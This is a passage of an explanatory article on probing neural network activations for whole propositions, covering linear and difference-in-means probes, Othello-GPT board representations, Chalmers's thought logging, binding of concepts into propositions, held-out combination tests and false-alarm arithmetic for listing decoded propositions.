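# Decoding whole propositions from neural networks: compositional and open-ended probing

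## What a probe reads, and what a proposition is

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network carries while it processes an input. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records its internal activity, labels each input with some fact about it, and trains a small second model, the probe, to predict the label from the recorded activity. If the probe also predicts accurately on new inputs, the activity carries information about that fact. Most probes test for a single fact chosen in advance. Compositional and open-ended probing are attempts to decode whole statements from their parts, and eventually statements that nobody thought to test for.

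Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the practice to 2015 studies of word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, likened their probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. Like a thermometer, a probe does not alter what it measures, because the network stays frozen while the probe learns.

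### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer adds to this list the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the output of a feed-forward step, which works on each position separately. The running sum at one token after one layer is called an activation, and this is the state that Sadeghi and Becker (2026) probe in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. An activation contains several thousand numbers in the language models they studied and 512 in the small game-playing network described below.

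A linear probe turns an activation h into a score:

score = w·h + b

The probe has one weight in w for each number in h. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b to get a score. A score above zero counts as yes, and a score below zero counts as no. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of possible activations, and b sets where along that direction the boundary between yes and no falls.

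There are two common ways to find w. Logistic regression adjusts the weights step by step until the labelled examples fall on the correct sides of the line. A difference-in-means probe calculates w directly, as the average activation of the yes examples minus the average activation of the no examples. A natural choice of b puts the line halfway between the two averages, as *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) does.

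An invented example shows how the two can differ. Suppose activations have only two numbers, that a statement's truth adds 2 to the first, and that its length, which is irrelevant, adds 2 to both.

| Statement | Activation | Score with w = (2, 0), b = −6 | Score with w = (1, −1), b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| false, short | (1, 1) | −4 | −1 |
| false, long | (3, 3) | 0 | −1 |
| true, short | (3, 1) | 0 | 1 |
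| true, long | (5, 3) | 4 | 1 |

The true statements average (4, 2) and the false ones (2, 2), so the difference in means is (2, 0). The halfway point is (3, 2), which gives b = −6. This probe gives both the long falsehood and the short truth a score of zero. Logistic regression would tend towards the direction (1, −1), which subtracts the second number from the first. This cancels the effect of length and classifies all four statements correctly.

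Suppose someone wants to turn the short falsehood into a truth by changing its activation. Adding the difference in means, (2, 0), moves it from (1, 1) to (3, 1), the activation of the short truth. Moving it along the better classifier's direction until the classifier's score reaches 1 instead moves it to (2, 0), an activation that no statement in the example produces.

In real models too, a probe can read a fact well even though adding its direction to the activations has little effect on the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained both kinds of probe on true and false statements about cities, using the language model LLaMA-2-13B. They then added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary and measured how far the model's answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the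 model labelled the falsehoods TRUE as confidently as it did real truths. The logistic direction scored 0.13 and the difference in means 0.77, although the two probes classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. In the larger 70B model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.58. Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between the two extremes in three newer models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that worked best for changing the model's behaviour lay closer to the difference in means than those that read the concept best.

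### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

What a probe reads may be a concept, such as nurse or Italy, or a proposition, such as that Greg is a nurse. A proposition can be true or false. A concept by itself can be neither. The philosopher David Chalmers builds on this distinction in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and starts from the standard view that propositions are structures composed of concepts. (A rival view treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it holds.)

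Chalmers's example shows why the difference matters for safety. Suppose an interpretability tool detects that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system. The system might be representing the instruction to kill humans or the instruction not to, and the active concepts alone don't determine which.

A system can take different attitudes toward the same proposition. Chalmers imagines a system that represents members of some demographic group being denied loans. If this is a belief, the system has a model of a social fact, but if it is a goal, the system is working to bring the denials about. Other attitudes include intention, credence (belief by degrees), and supposition, as when someone supposes that it is raining to work out whether the match would go ahead.

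Attitudes also differ in whether they are active. A sleeping person believes that Paris is the capital of France, but the belief isn't active then. Chalmers calls such attitudes dispositional and active ones occurrent. He suggests that a neural network's weights would encode dispositional attitudes and its activations would encode occurrent ones. Probes work on activations, so on this view they can detect only occurrent attitudes. People also dispute whether a language model has beliefs or goals in the full human sense. Chalmers sets this question aside by allowing "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat could have.

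### The Othello board

The standard case of probing for propositions uses the board game Othello, which is played on an 8-by-8 board with four discs in the centre at the start. Players take turns placing a disc so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. The disc on a square can therefore change colour many times, and its current colour depends on the sequence of moves so far.

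In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its input was a list of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares that start empty. It had no access to the rules or to a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases. Memorised games cannot explain this, because Li and colleagues also picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it from the training data, and trained again. The error rate was still only 0.02% on sequences absent from training.

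They then trained probes on the activations to classify each square as black, white or empty. Each answer corresponds to a proposition, for instance that there is a black disc on e4. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer. Nonlinear probes, which are themselves small neural networks, got down to 1.7%.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that a nonlinear probe might have worked out the board itself when Othello-GPT had not. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this worry by changing the labels. Othello-GPT always predicts a move for the player whose turn it is, so they labelled discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to that player, instead of black or white as the first probes had. A linear probe trained with these labels reached 99.6% accuracy,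 which showed that the board was linearly readable. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, count 64 × 3 = 192 directions in the full set of such probes, one for each combination of square and state.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) argues that a probe's score means little until we know how well the same property can be predicted from the input alone. For Othello, Garg trained a classifier on a summary of the moves that includes who placed each disc but ignores every later change of colour. It identified black, white and empty squares with 80% accuracy. The linear black-or-white probe reached only 74% in Garg's analysis, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks the colour changes. The "mine" or "yours" probe reached 99% against a comparable baseline of 81%, which is hard to explain unless the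 activations encode the results of those changes.

### Why editing shows more than reading

Even a perfect probe score doesn't show that the network uses the decoded information in its own task, because the probe is trained separately from the network. Belinkov regards this as a main limitation of probing. A network's activations can carry information about its input even when the network hasn't learned to use it. When Li and colleagues probed a version of Othello-GPT with random, untrained weights, linear probes had an error rate of about 27%, well below the 47% that comes from calling every square empty.

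*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers an analogy. Someone is playing Othello, and an unseen listener calls out next moves that are nearly always legal. The player then finds two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the board. The listener may be using the seeds to choose the calls, or the layout may be a by-product that plays no part in them. To find out, the player can swap one seed and listen to the next call.

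Li and colleagues gave Othello-GPT an unfinished game, chose one square, and altered the activations at the latest move until the probe decoded a different state for that square. They left the list of moves unchanged. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as an error each legal move the network missed and each illegal move it predicted. The predictions contained 2.68 errors on average without the edit and 0.12 with it. In a second set of 1,000 cases, the altered boards were ones that no legal game can reach, and average errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more informative because no training game could have supplied the right answers for such boards.

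Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by simply adding a probe's direction to the activations at each layer. This reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one. Lee and colleagues later combined several edits at once and still found almost no errors.

A probe shows that an activation varies with the state of the board, which could happen for many reasons. Editing, like any controlled experiment, holds the input fixed and changes only the activation, so any change in the output must come from the edit. Chalmers connects the two methods with two families of philosophical theory about what makes a state represent something, one based on the information the state carries about the world (upstream) and the other on how the system uses it (downstream). The Othello work has evidence of both kinds, the first from probes and the second from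 edits.

An edit can still mislead when the test of its effect is coarse. Marks and Tegmark also derived a direction from text that stated no facts and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. Probes trained on this text were poor at telling truth from falsehood. Yet adding the text's difference in means to the representations of false vocabulary statements moved LLaMA-2-13B towards TRUE by 0.70 on the same scale as before, possibly because truth and likelihood are closely correlated in those statements. When a test has only two possible answers, a direction for something else can pass as a direction for truth. Othello is a stricter test because the edit has to produce a particular set of legal moves out of 60 squares.

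However, the Othello evidence is about a narrow skill. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board, so it probably has other ways to find them as well. According to *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), models that almost always make legal Othello moves do not use the board when they learn a new task from a few examples. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) cite earlier work in which a version trained on championship games could treat the same board differently depending on the opening that led to it. They take this as a sign that near-perfect decoding of the board can coexist with memorised patterns in the moves. The edits justify saying that Othello-GPT represents a disc on e4 and uses that in choosing moves, but they do not show that it has a general-purpose model of the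 game.

### Thought logging

Chalmers proposes thought logging as a goal for this whole line of research. A thought logger would take the computational facts about an AI system and relevant facts about its surroundings, and produce a running record of as many of the system's propositional attitudes as possible. In Chalmers's sample log, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, adopts that move as a goal and then makes it. Each entry gives both the attitude and the whole proposition.

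A complete log may be impossible even in principle, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes *p or q* for every *q*, and so has infinitely many beliefs. Chalmers suggests logging only occurrent attitudes, logging only the most important attitudes, or searching for those that meet some criterion. More ambitious logs would also include the system's reasons for each attitude, or the mechanism behind it.

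The Othello probes produce part of the entry that this goal calls for. They recover propositions, and the edits show that the network uses those propositions as the current state of the game, which is at least belief-like. But the probes cover only 192 statements that researchers wrote beforehand, and Chalmers objects that such a method can never find an unanticipated one. The probes therefore allow querying, which means testing activations for a proposition someone has stated, but not listing, which means producing the propositions a network represents when nobody has specified which ones to look for.

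## Why one probe per proposition misses how propositions are built

The 192 directions for the Othello board cover every proposition of the form "this square is in that state". No such short list covers the statements that can be made in language, and those statements can share parts. Both facts are problems for a method that trains a separate probe for each proposition.

### Counting propositions

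With 100 names, 100 jobs and the single relation *works as*, any name can go with any job, so just 200 concepts yield 100 × 100 = 10,000 propositions. The number of propositions grows faster for relations with more places. A hundred people can fill the three places of *x recommended y to z* in 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 ways, including cases where one person fills more than one place.

A per-proposition probe scores only one proposition, so a probe for whether Greg is a nurse gives no score for whether Laura is. Covering every pairing of person and occupation therefore takes as many probes as the number of people multiplied by the number of occupations, although the number of concepts is only their sum. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) gives this as the reason for detecting concepts first and building propositions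 from them.

Whole sentences are more numerous still. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe (roughly 4 × 10^17).

Linear probes are small, though, which weakens the argument. Feng and colleagues worked with a 13-billion-parameter model whose activations contain 5,120 numbers. Ten thousand linear probes for that model would have about 51 million weights, less than half a percent of the model's size. Even a million probes would have fewer weights than the model.

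Getting enough labeled text is the harder problem. Suppose each training text gives two people a job each, chosen at random, and each probe needs 100 texts that contain what it should detect. Every text mentions two names and two jobs, so 5,000 texts supply enough examples of all 200 concepts. But each text makes only two of the 10,000 propositions true, so the separate probes need 500,000 texts. A researcher who can generate text automatically could produce that many for one relation, though probably not for every relation in a language. The number of propositions is a much bigger problem for listing everything the network represents than for checking one proposition, because someone who wants to know one thing about Greg needs only one probe.

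### Sums of concepts lose the pairing

It would be cheaper to detect the 200 concepts and stop there, but the result would leave out who has which job. Suppose a network represents a text by adding up one vector (one list of numbers) for each concept in it:

- "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." becomes Greg + nurse + Laura + physicist.
- "Greg is a physicist. Laura is a nurse." becomes Greg + physicist + Laura + nurse.

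The order of addition makes no difference, so both texts produce the same activation. No probe, however complex, can tell them apart.

Giving each concept a role distinguishes "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", but it fails when there are two statements. Fodor and Pylyshyn consider representing "John loves Mary" as a set of three features: John-as-agent, loves, and Mary-as-patient (here, the one who is loved). Under this scheme, "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" produces exactly the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because Mary-as-patient doesn't specify whether Mary is loved or hated.

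More specific features, such as being the one who loves Mary, would fix this case. But we would then need almost as many features as sentences, which brings back the counting problem. Fodor and Pylyshyn add in a footnote that even these features can't distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary".

### Why a linear probe cannot read a pairing from an additive code

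A transformer has information about word order, so its activations needn't be plain sums of concepts. But a stronger result also applies to many codes that record order.

Consider texts that give one job to Greg and the other to Laura, where the jobs are nurse and physicist. Two facts then fix the whole text: which name comes first and which job comes first. Let x be 1 if Greg comes first and 0 if Laura does. Let y be 1 if nurse comes first and 0 if physicist does. An additive code has the form

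activation = h₀ + x·u + y·v

where h₀, u and v are fixed vectors. The first name makes its own contribution and the first job makes its own, and neither contribution depends on the other. A linear probe multiplies and adds, so its score has the same form, c + px + qy, for some numbers c, p and q.

| Text | x | y | Is Greg a nurse? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist. | 1 | 1 | yes | c + p + q |
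| Laura is a physicist. Greg is a nurse. | 0 | 0 | yes | c |
| Greg is a physicist. Laura is a nurse. | 1 | 0 | no | c + p |
| Laura is a nurse. Greg is a physicist. | 0 | 1 | no | c + q |

The two "yes" scores add up to 2c + p + q, and so do the two "no" scores, whatever the weights. If a threshold separated the cases, both "yes" scores would be above it and neither "no" score would be, so the "yes" total would be larger. The totals are equal, so no such threshold exists, and more training data or longer activations would not help.

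Unlike the plain sum, this code normally gives the four texts four different activations. The information is there, but a linear probe can't extract it. What it lacks is a product. Greg is a nurse exactly when

1 − x − y + 2xy = 1

and every function of two yes-or-no variables is some constant plus multiples of x, y and xy. An additive code supplies everything in that formula except xy.

In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in DINOv2-Large, a vision model that condenses each image into a summary activation. Their images contained 18 coloured shapes, and the probes had to recover which colours went with which shapes. Huang and colleagues measured how much of this information the probes recovered beyond what follows from knowing which colours and shapes were present. Linear probes recovered 0.8%. Quadratic probes, which can multiply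 pairs of numbers in the activation, recovered 37.9%, and deep neural networks recovered only slightly more, 42.4%.

They also made the quadratic probes share weights, so that the probe for a red square and the probe for a red circle used the same weights for red. The original probes made 63.0% fewer errors than always guessing that an object was absent. With weight sharing, the probes had a sixth as many weights and still made 57.7% fewer errors. The summary therefore seems to encode combinations largely through their parts. But Huang and colleagues didn't edit the activations, so their results don't show that the model uses this information.

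The proof assumes an additive code, but a network can compute the product itself. A neuron that outputs x + y − 1 when this is positive, and zero otherwise, computes xy exactly. Once that output is part of the activation, the code is no longer additive and a linear probe can read the pairing. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) shows that one layer with two neurons is enough to make "both" and "either" linearly readable if a linear readout gives each of the two features with only a small error on every input. It also shows that if a linear probe can only separate the yes cases from the no cases for each feature, their combination may not be linearly readable, even when the two directions are at right angles.

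Language models seem to compute such combinations, sometimes for no apparent reason. A forum post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, describes linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B that could tell whether a statement had exactly one of two unrelated features, beginning with "Alice:" instead of "Bob:" and containing the word "not". This has the same logical form as the pairing of names and jobs, with yes and no swapped. One reader suggested that the model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present, which would leave a trace that a probe can find. Another reader tried a similar pair of features in a different model, where probes read each feature with over 90% accuracy but reached at most 75% on the combination. A probe for "at least one" gets 75% without any product, since it is right in three of the four cases.

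In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) give a general reason to expect linear probes to succeed in large networks. A linear probe can read almost any smooth function of the input once the network has enough nonlinear features, even random ones. In their simulation, a linear probe recovered two hidden numbers almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 units wide. Untrained and trained networks differed mainly in how much of their activity the two numbers explained, which was about 20% in wide untrained networks and over 99% in a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights.

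The proof applies to one kind of code, and real activations may well be of a different kind. A probe for "Greg is a nurse" can succeed in a language model, but only if the network has combined names and jobs nonlinearly somewhere. The probe's success doesn't show how the network combined them, or whether the same mechanism would pair Laura with a job.

### Systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn's best-known argument is about abilities that come together. They wrote against connectionism, the programme of explaining thought with networks of simple units, and argued roughly as follows:

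1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. If the two thoughts were unrelated wholes, this would be a coincidence.
3. If both thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, it is what one would expect.
4. So thoughts probably have parts.

They call the pattern in the first step systematicity, and contrast it with learning a language from a phrase book. A tourist could memorise the sentence for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say "Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat", whereas a native speaker who can say one can always say the other.

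Separately trained probes are like the phrase book. The probes for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" share no weights, so a researcher with labels for only one of the statements learns nothing about the other, even if the network represents both in the same way.

However, Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion is about how a mind represents things, while a probe is a measuring instrument. A phrase book can describe English accurately even though English is not a list of fixed phrases. Similarly, every probe in the set may be right about its own proposition, but the set has no way of extending to a new combination.

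One connectionist reply, *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (Chater and Oaksford, 1990), pointed out that the argument assumes networks have no structured representations, although many researchers had already tried to build them into networks. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several models proposed as answers, including one by Chalmers, but says it is unclear whether they meet the challenge.

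*Systematicity redux* explains that the challenge is hard to meet partly because it is a dilemma. If a network can't account for systematicity, it is an inadequate theory of the mind. If it accounts for systematicity by implementing a language of thought, a system of sentence-like mental symbols, it is no alternative to the theory Fodor and Pylyshyn already held. This part of the dispute matters little for probing, because if a network builds its representations from shared parts, a probe could use those parts whether or not they amount to a language of thought.

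It matters more whether language models are systematic at all. Chalmers discusses an experiment in which researchers edited the weights of GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model even produced advice to fly to Rome to see it. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. This experiment concerns knowledge stored in weights, which may behave differently from what a model represents while reading a text, but it is still a reason to test for systematicity instead of assuming it. If a network stores related propositions separately, separate probes will describe it more accurately than a probe that assumes shared parts.

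### Chalmers's diagnosis and the Othello board

Chalmers argues that standard probing fails to find unanticipated propositions for two connected reasons. It is highly supervised, since each proposition needs a separate probe trained on labelled examples. It also gives no special role to the compositional structure of propositions, so it can't use that structure to find propositions that no probe was trained for. He adds that labelling the examples requires someone to know the truth about the situation, which is easy in artificial settings such as Othello and much harder in realistic ones.

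Othello is one of Chalmers's own examples, yet these faults seem not to matter there. Each square has three possible states, so there are 3^64 conceivable boards, or about 3 × 10^30. Yet a separate probe for each square seems to be enough to handle all these combinations.

They can do so because a board is a list of 64 answers, one for each square. Although the number of possible boards is enormous, there are only 192 basic propositions. Labels are also plentiful, since the rules of the game determine the state of every square after every move. Each position therefore provides an example for all 64 probes, whereas a text about two people makes only two of the 10,000 job propositions true.

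In Othello, there is also no pairing to work out, because each square is always present, in the same place and in exactly one state. A network can therefore reserve a direction for each combination of square and state, such as *e4 is mine*, and add up the 64 that currently hold. The sum preserves the pairings because each term already contains one. Othello-GPT's activations have 512 numbers, enough for the 192 independent directions this requires. The same scheme would need 10,000 directions for names and jobs, too many to be independent in an activation with 5,120 numbers. A network could fit them in by letting them overlap, but this would cause some interference.

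The advantage disappears for propositions that relate one square to another. For example, the squares d4 and e4 always hold discs, and the proposition that these two discs have the same colour is true when both are mine or both are yours, and false in the two cases where they differ. If the code only adds up one vector per square, and the rest of the board stays the same, a linear probe's scores for the two true cases again add up to the same total as its scores for the two false ones. By the earlier proof, no linear probe can read the proposition from the summed vectors.

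Whether a move is legal also depends on several squares together. Cao and colleagues sort each of the 60 playable squares into seven categories, one for legal moves and six for different rule violations, and use a second family of linear probes to read them. This adds 420 propositions to the original 192. Othello-GPT must compute legality to predict moves, so its activations can contain more than a sum over squares. But they might not represent a relation that its task doesn't require.

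Even for single squares, separate probes don't individually capture how the squares relate to each other. When *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* projected the probes' directions onto two dimensions, neighbouring squares appeared next to each other, reproducing the board's grid. Lee and colleagues trained a factored probe, which learns one vector per square and one per colour and combines them. It matched the 99% accuracy of the separate probes with about 58% of their parameters.

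Part of that saving doesn't depend on shared structure. Only the differences between a square's three scores affect the answer, so two directions per square are enough, which reduces 192 directions to 128. The factored probe used 104, so sharing between squares saved only another 24, as one might expect with only three states to share. With 100 names and 100 jobs, sharing could save far more. The factored probe also shows that a probe can avoid one of the two faults Chalmers describes and still have the other. It uses the parts of a proposition, but it still learns from labels for every square and covers the same 192 propositions as before.

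## What counts as a proposition no one anticipated

The factored Othello probe uses the parts of propositions but still covers only the original 192. A method can go beyond such a list in several senses, and it may succeed in one and fail in the others.

Whether a proposition is new depends on the decoder and the people who built it, and the network may already have learned the content well. A language model's training data probably includes many mentions of nurses called Greg, but "Greg is a nurse" is still new to a probe whose training examples never paired that name with that job.

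### Kinds of novelty

Suppose a decoder has learned from plain statements about where people live and what jobs they have. A proposition could be new to it in any of these ways:

| What is new | Example | Train on | Test on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A combination of known parts | Greg is a nurse. | Greg in every job except nurse, and other people as nurses | Greg as a nurse |
| A part of a known type | Ingrid is a nurse. | Half of the names | The other half |
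| A relation | Greg supervises Laura. | *Works as* and *lives in* | *Supervises* |
| A logical form | Greg is not a nurse. | Plain statements | Negations, conditionals, quantified statements, reports of belief |
| A subject nobody asks about | Greg is lying about his job. | Any texts | Content unknown to whoever runs the decoder |

New wording does not by itself make a proposition unanticipated. Feng and colleagues trained their probes on template sentences and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations, which are harder to read but express the same kinds of proposition.

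Decoding a proposition with an unseen name requires identifying the name and linking it to the right job. Feng and colleagues tested the linking on new names and countries by splitting both into training and test groups. But their name detector picks from a fixed set of 60 names, so it could never output "Ingrid" if that name weren't in the set.

Relations can be hard to tell apart when they connect the same types of thing. In Feng and colleagues' data, a country always means the place where someone lives, and their method uses this to infer the relation. Given "Greg was born in Italy", the method could only report that Greg lives in Italy.

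When a proposition has a new logical form, a decoder can find the right concepts, pair them correctly and still be wrong. "Greg is not a nurse", "If Greg is a nurse, Laura is a physicist" and "Laura believes that Greg is a nurse" all connect Greg with nursing, but none of them asserts that Greg is a nurse. A quantified statement such as "Every nurse lives in Italy" doesn't name a person to pair with the country.

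Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tried a split of this kind in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate true from false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", and tested the probes on other logical forms. The score is the chance that a probe gives a random true statement a higher value than a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes from layers 4 to 10 were almost perfect on plain statements but scored close to 0 on negated ones, because they ranked false statements above true ones. A probe would produce this result if its output depended on whether the city matched the country and was unaffected by the word "not". Probes from the middle layers did not have this problem.

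Counting was harder. One set of statements had the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. At layer 25, a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on these, while a probe trained on the five-city lists scored 0.82. So the activations contained usable information about the longer lists, but the direction learned from the shorter ones did not capture it. Poulis and colleagues could not rule out the difference in length as a cause.

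Results for "and" and "or" are more encouraging. The probes in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) generalised to both, though less well to "or" on three topics. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) included negated statements in its probes' training data and found that accuracy on fourteen new datasets varied by layer, peaking at layer 16 in LLaMA-3.1-8B. All these probes only classify statements that the model has just read, so success with "not" doesn't mean they could produce the sentence "Greg is not a nurse".

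An ordinary train-test split can't test whether a decoder finds subjects nobody thought to ask about, because anyone who labels a subject has already thought of it. Instead, one group could choose the content while another runs the decoder without knowing what was chosen. This would show how much of that content the decoder misses. It would be a weaker test of false alarms, since an unexpected output might be a real discovery that the first group hadn't planned. Chalmers imagines a still harder case, propositions that neither our language nor the system's can express, which we would need new notation to log.

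### Held-out combinations

Researchers usually split examples into training and test sets at random. Most combinations then appear in both, so a high test score is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones. *Complexity Induction* (2026) reports an extreme case, an image classifier with over 99% accuracy in ordinary validation but 0% on combinations of colour and shape missing from its training data. Each missing combination was a separate class, so the classifier had no examples to learn it from. A set of per-proposition probes has the same problem.

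Neuroscientists who decode brain activity have a stricter test, called cross-condition generalisation. A standard decoder is tested on new trials of the conditions it was trained on, but this test uses conditions left out of training, as *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* explains. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* applies the test to eight conditions, combining two colours, two shapes and two widths. To test colour, the researchers trained a decoder on some conditions of each colour, tested it on the others, and averaged the scores over 36 ways of dividing the conditions. A high score indicates that the brain encodes colour in much the same way whatever the shape and width.

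For artificial networks, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) split the combinations systematically between training and testing in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* They took two properties with n values each and included only k combinations for each value in training. With four colours, four shapes and k = 2, training covers 8 of the 16 combinations and the other 8 are for testing.

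They proved that two combinations per value are enough if a network represents each image by adding a colour vector to a shape vector, provided these vectors are sufficiently independent. Suppose the training images show a red circle, a red square, a blue square, a blue triangle, a green triangle and a green circle. There is no red triangle, but its representation follows from three of the others:

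red square − blue square + blue triangle = red triangle

The two squares cancel, as do the two blues.

Real networks fell short of this. Uselis and colleagues trained networks from scratch on three values per property and two combinations per value. Accuracy was close to 100% on familiar combinations, but accuracy in recognising coloured digits dropped by about 78% on new ones. In a related test with one combination per value, accuracy still dropped by 60–80% with four times as many images, whereas adding new combinations helped. Large pretrained vision models did better. Given two combinations per value, the best of them identified some properties in new combinations with over 90% accuracy, though none was perfect. These results may overstate the models' accuracy, because Uselis and colleagues chose the version of each model that scored best on the test combinations.

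The additive code makes this task easy, but by the earlier proof, a linear probe cannot tell from that kind of code whether Greg or Laura is the nurse. That problem doesn't arise in the images Uselis and colleagues used, because each has only one labelled object, so a probe that has found red and triangle has nothing left to pair. A held-out combination tests pairing only when the input also contains something else that the parts could belong to.

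Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, came closer to such a test. They trained an agent to explore a simulated room full of objects, then trained a separate decoder to answer questions such as "What shape is the blue object?" from the agent's internal state. In one experiment they left certain combinations out of the decoder's training. For instance, the training might include blue cars and green tables, but no question about a blue object with the answer "table". The decoder did somewhat worse on the missing combinations than in training, but far better than chance. Detecting that there was a table somewhere in the room would not have been enough to do this. Das and colleagues concluded that the decoder works compositionally, but said they had only circumstantial evidence that the agent's internal state is compositional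 too.

### Querying and listing

A decoder could handle new combinations, names, relations and logical forms and still find nothing that its user hadn't thought of. For example, a decoder might take any sentence and correctly determine whether the network represents it. If the network represents that Greg is a nurse and that he is lying about his job, the decoder would confirm both, but only if the user thought to test both sentences.

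A question such as "What shape is the blue object?" gives the decoder a little more freedom. The user doesn't have to guess the answer, but still has to choose the object and the property.

Research on knowledge bases, which store facts as triples such as (Greg, works as, nurse), has a similar range of tasks. *On Evaluating Embedding Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (2018) describes two standard tests for models that predict missing facts. In triple classification, the model judges whether a complete triple is true. In entity ranking, the model ranks every possible replacement for a missing entry.

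Speranskaya, Schmitt and Roth found in *Ranking vs. Classifying* (2021) that a model can rank answers well but still produce a poor list of them. Suppose a model scores the right answer to one question 0.9 and the best wrong answer 0.8, while for another question the scores are 0.6 and 0.5. It ranks the right answer first both times, but any cut-off low enough to accept both right answers also accepts the wrong answer scored 0.8. Ranking also puts an answer first when none is right, for example when a text never mentions Greg's job.

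### The arithmetic of false alarms

A method that only answers queries can be used to list propositions by testing every candidate in turn, but with enough candidates, even a small error rate produces many errors.

Take the relation *x recommended y to z*, which a hundred people can fill in a million ways. Suppose 20 of these propositions are true and a probe recognises all 20, but also says yes to 0.1% of the false ones:

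false alarms = 999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

precision = 20 / (20 + 1,000) ≈ 2%

Precision, the share of accepted propositions that are true, is about 2% for this list, although the probe classifies 99.9% of all candidates correctly. It already accepts every true proposition, so precision can improve only if the probe accepts fewer false ones. For half the list to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 50,000.

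The same probe would be excellent for querying, because 99.9% of its yes answers would be correct if half the propositions people asked about were true. Researchers often test probes under these conditions (Poulis and colleagues used equal numbers of true and false statements), so a high score is weak evidence that a probe can produce a usable list. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same argument about software that looks for computer break-ins, where the false-alarm rate limits performance.

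Detecting the parts first removes most of the candidates. Suppose the text mentions only six of the hundred people. If a hundred name tests, one per person, make no mistakes, they leave 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 candidates, of which 196 are false. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would now produce about 0.2 false alarms on average, and 99% of the list would be true.

However, the false-alarm rate probably won't stay at 0.1%, since the remaining candidates are the difficult ones. Consider a probe that accepts a candidate whenever the text mentions all three people. It wrongly accepts only 196 of the million original candidates, a false-alarm rate of 0.02%, which is five times lower. Yet it can't distinguish who recommended whom, and it accepts all 216 of the remaining candidates. The relevant false-alarm rate is therefore the one among candidates whose parts all appear in the text. Triple classification has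 a related weakness, because its false facts come from replacing one entry with a random alternative, which may be unrelated to the rest of the fact.

Detecting parts first also has a cost. If the detector misses Greg, every proposition about Greg disappears from the list.

Feng and colleagues' texts show how large the reduction can be. Each text gives each of two people a country, a job and a favourite food. With 60 names, 16 countries, 14 jobs and 41 foods, there are 60 × (16 + 14 + 41) = 4,260 candidates. If the parts are detected perfectly, only two names and six attributes remain. These make 12 candidates, six of which are true.

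### Scoring a list

Feng and colleagues compare the decoded list with the true one using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of propositions in both lists by the number in at least one:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

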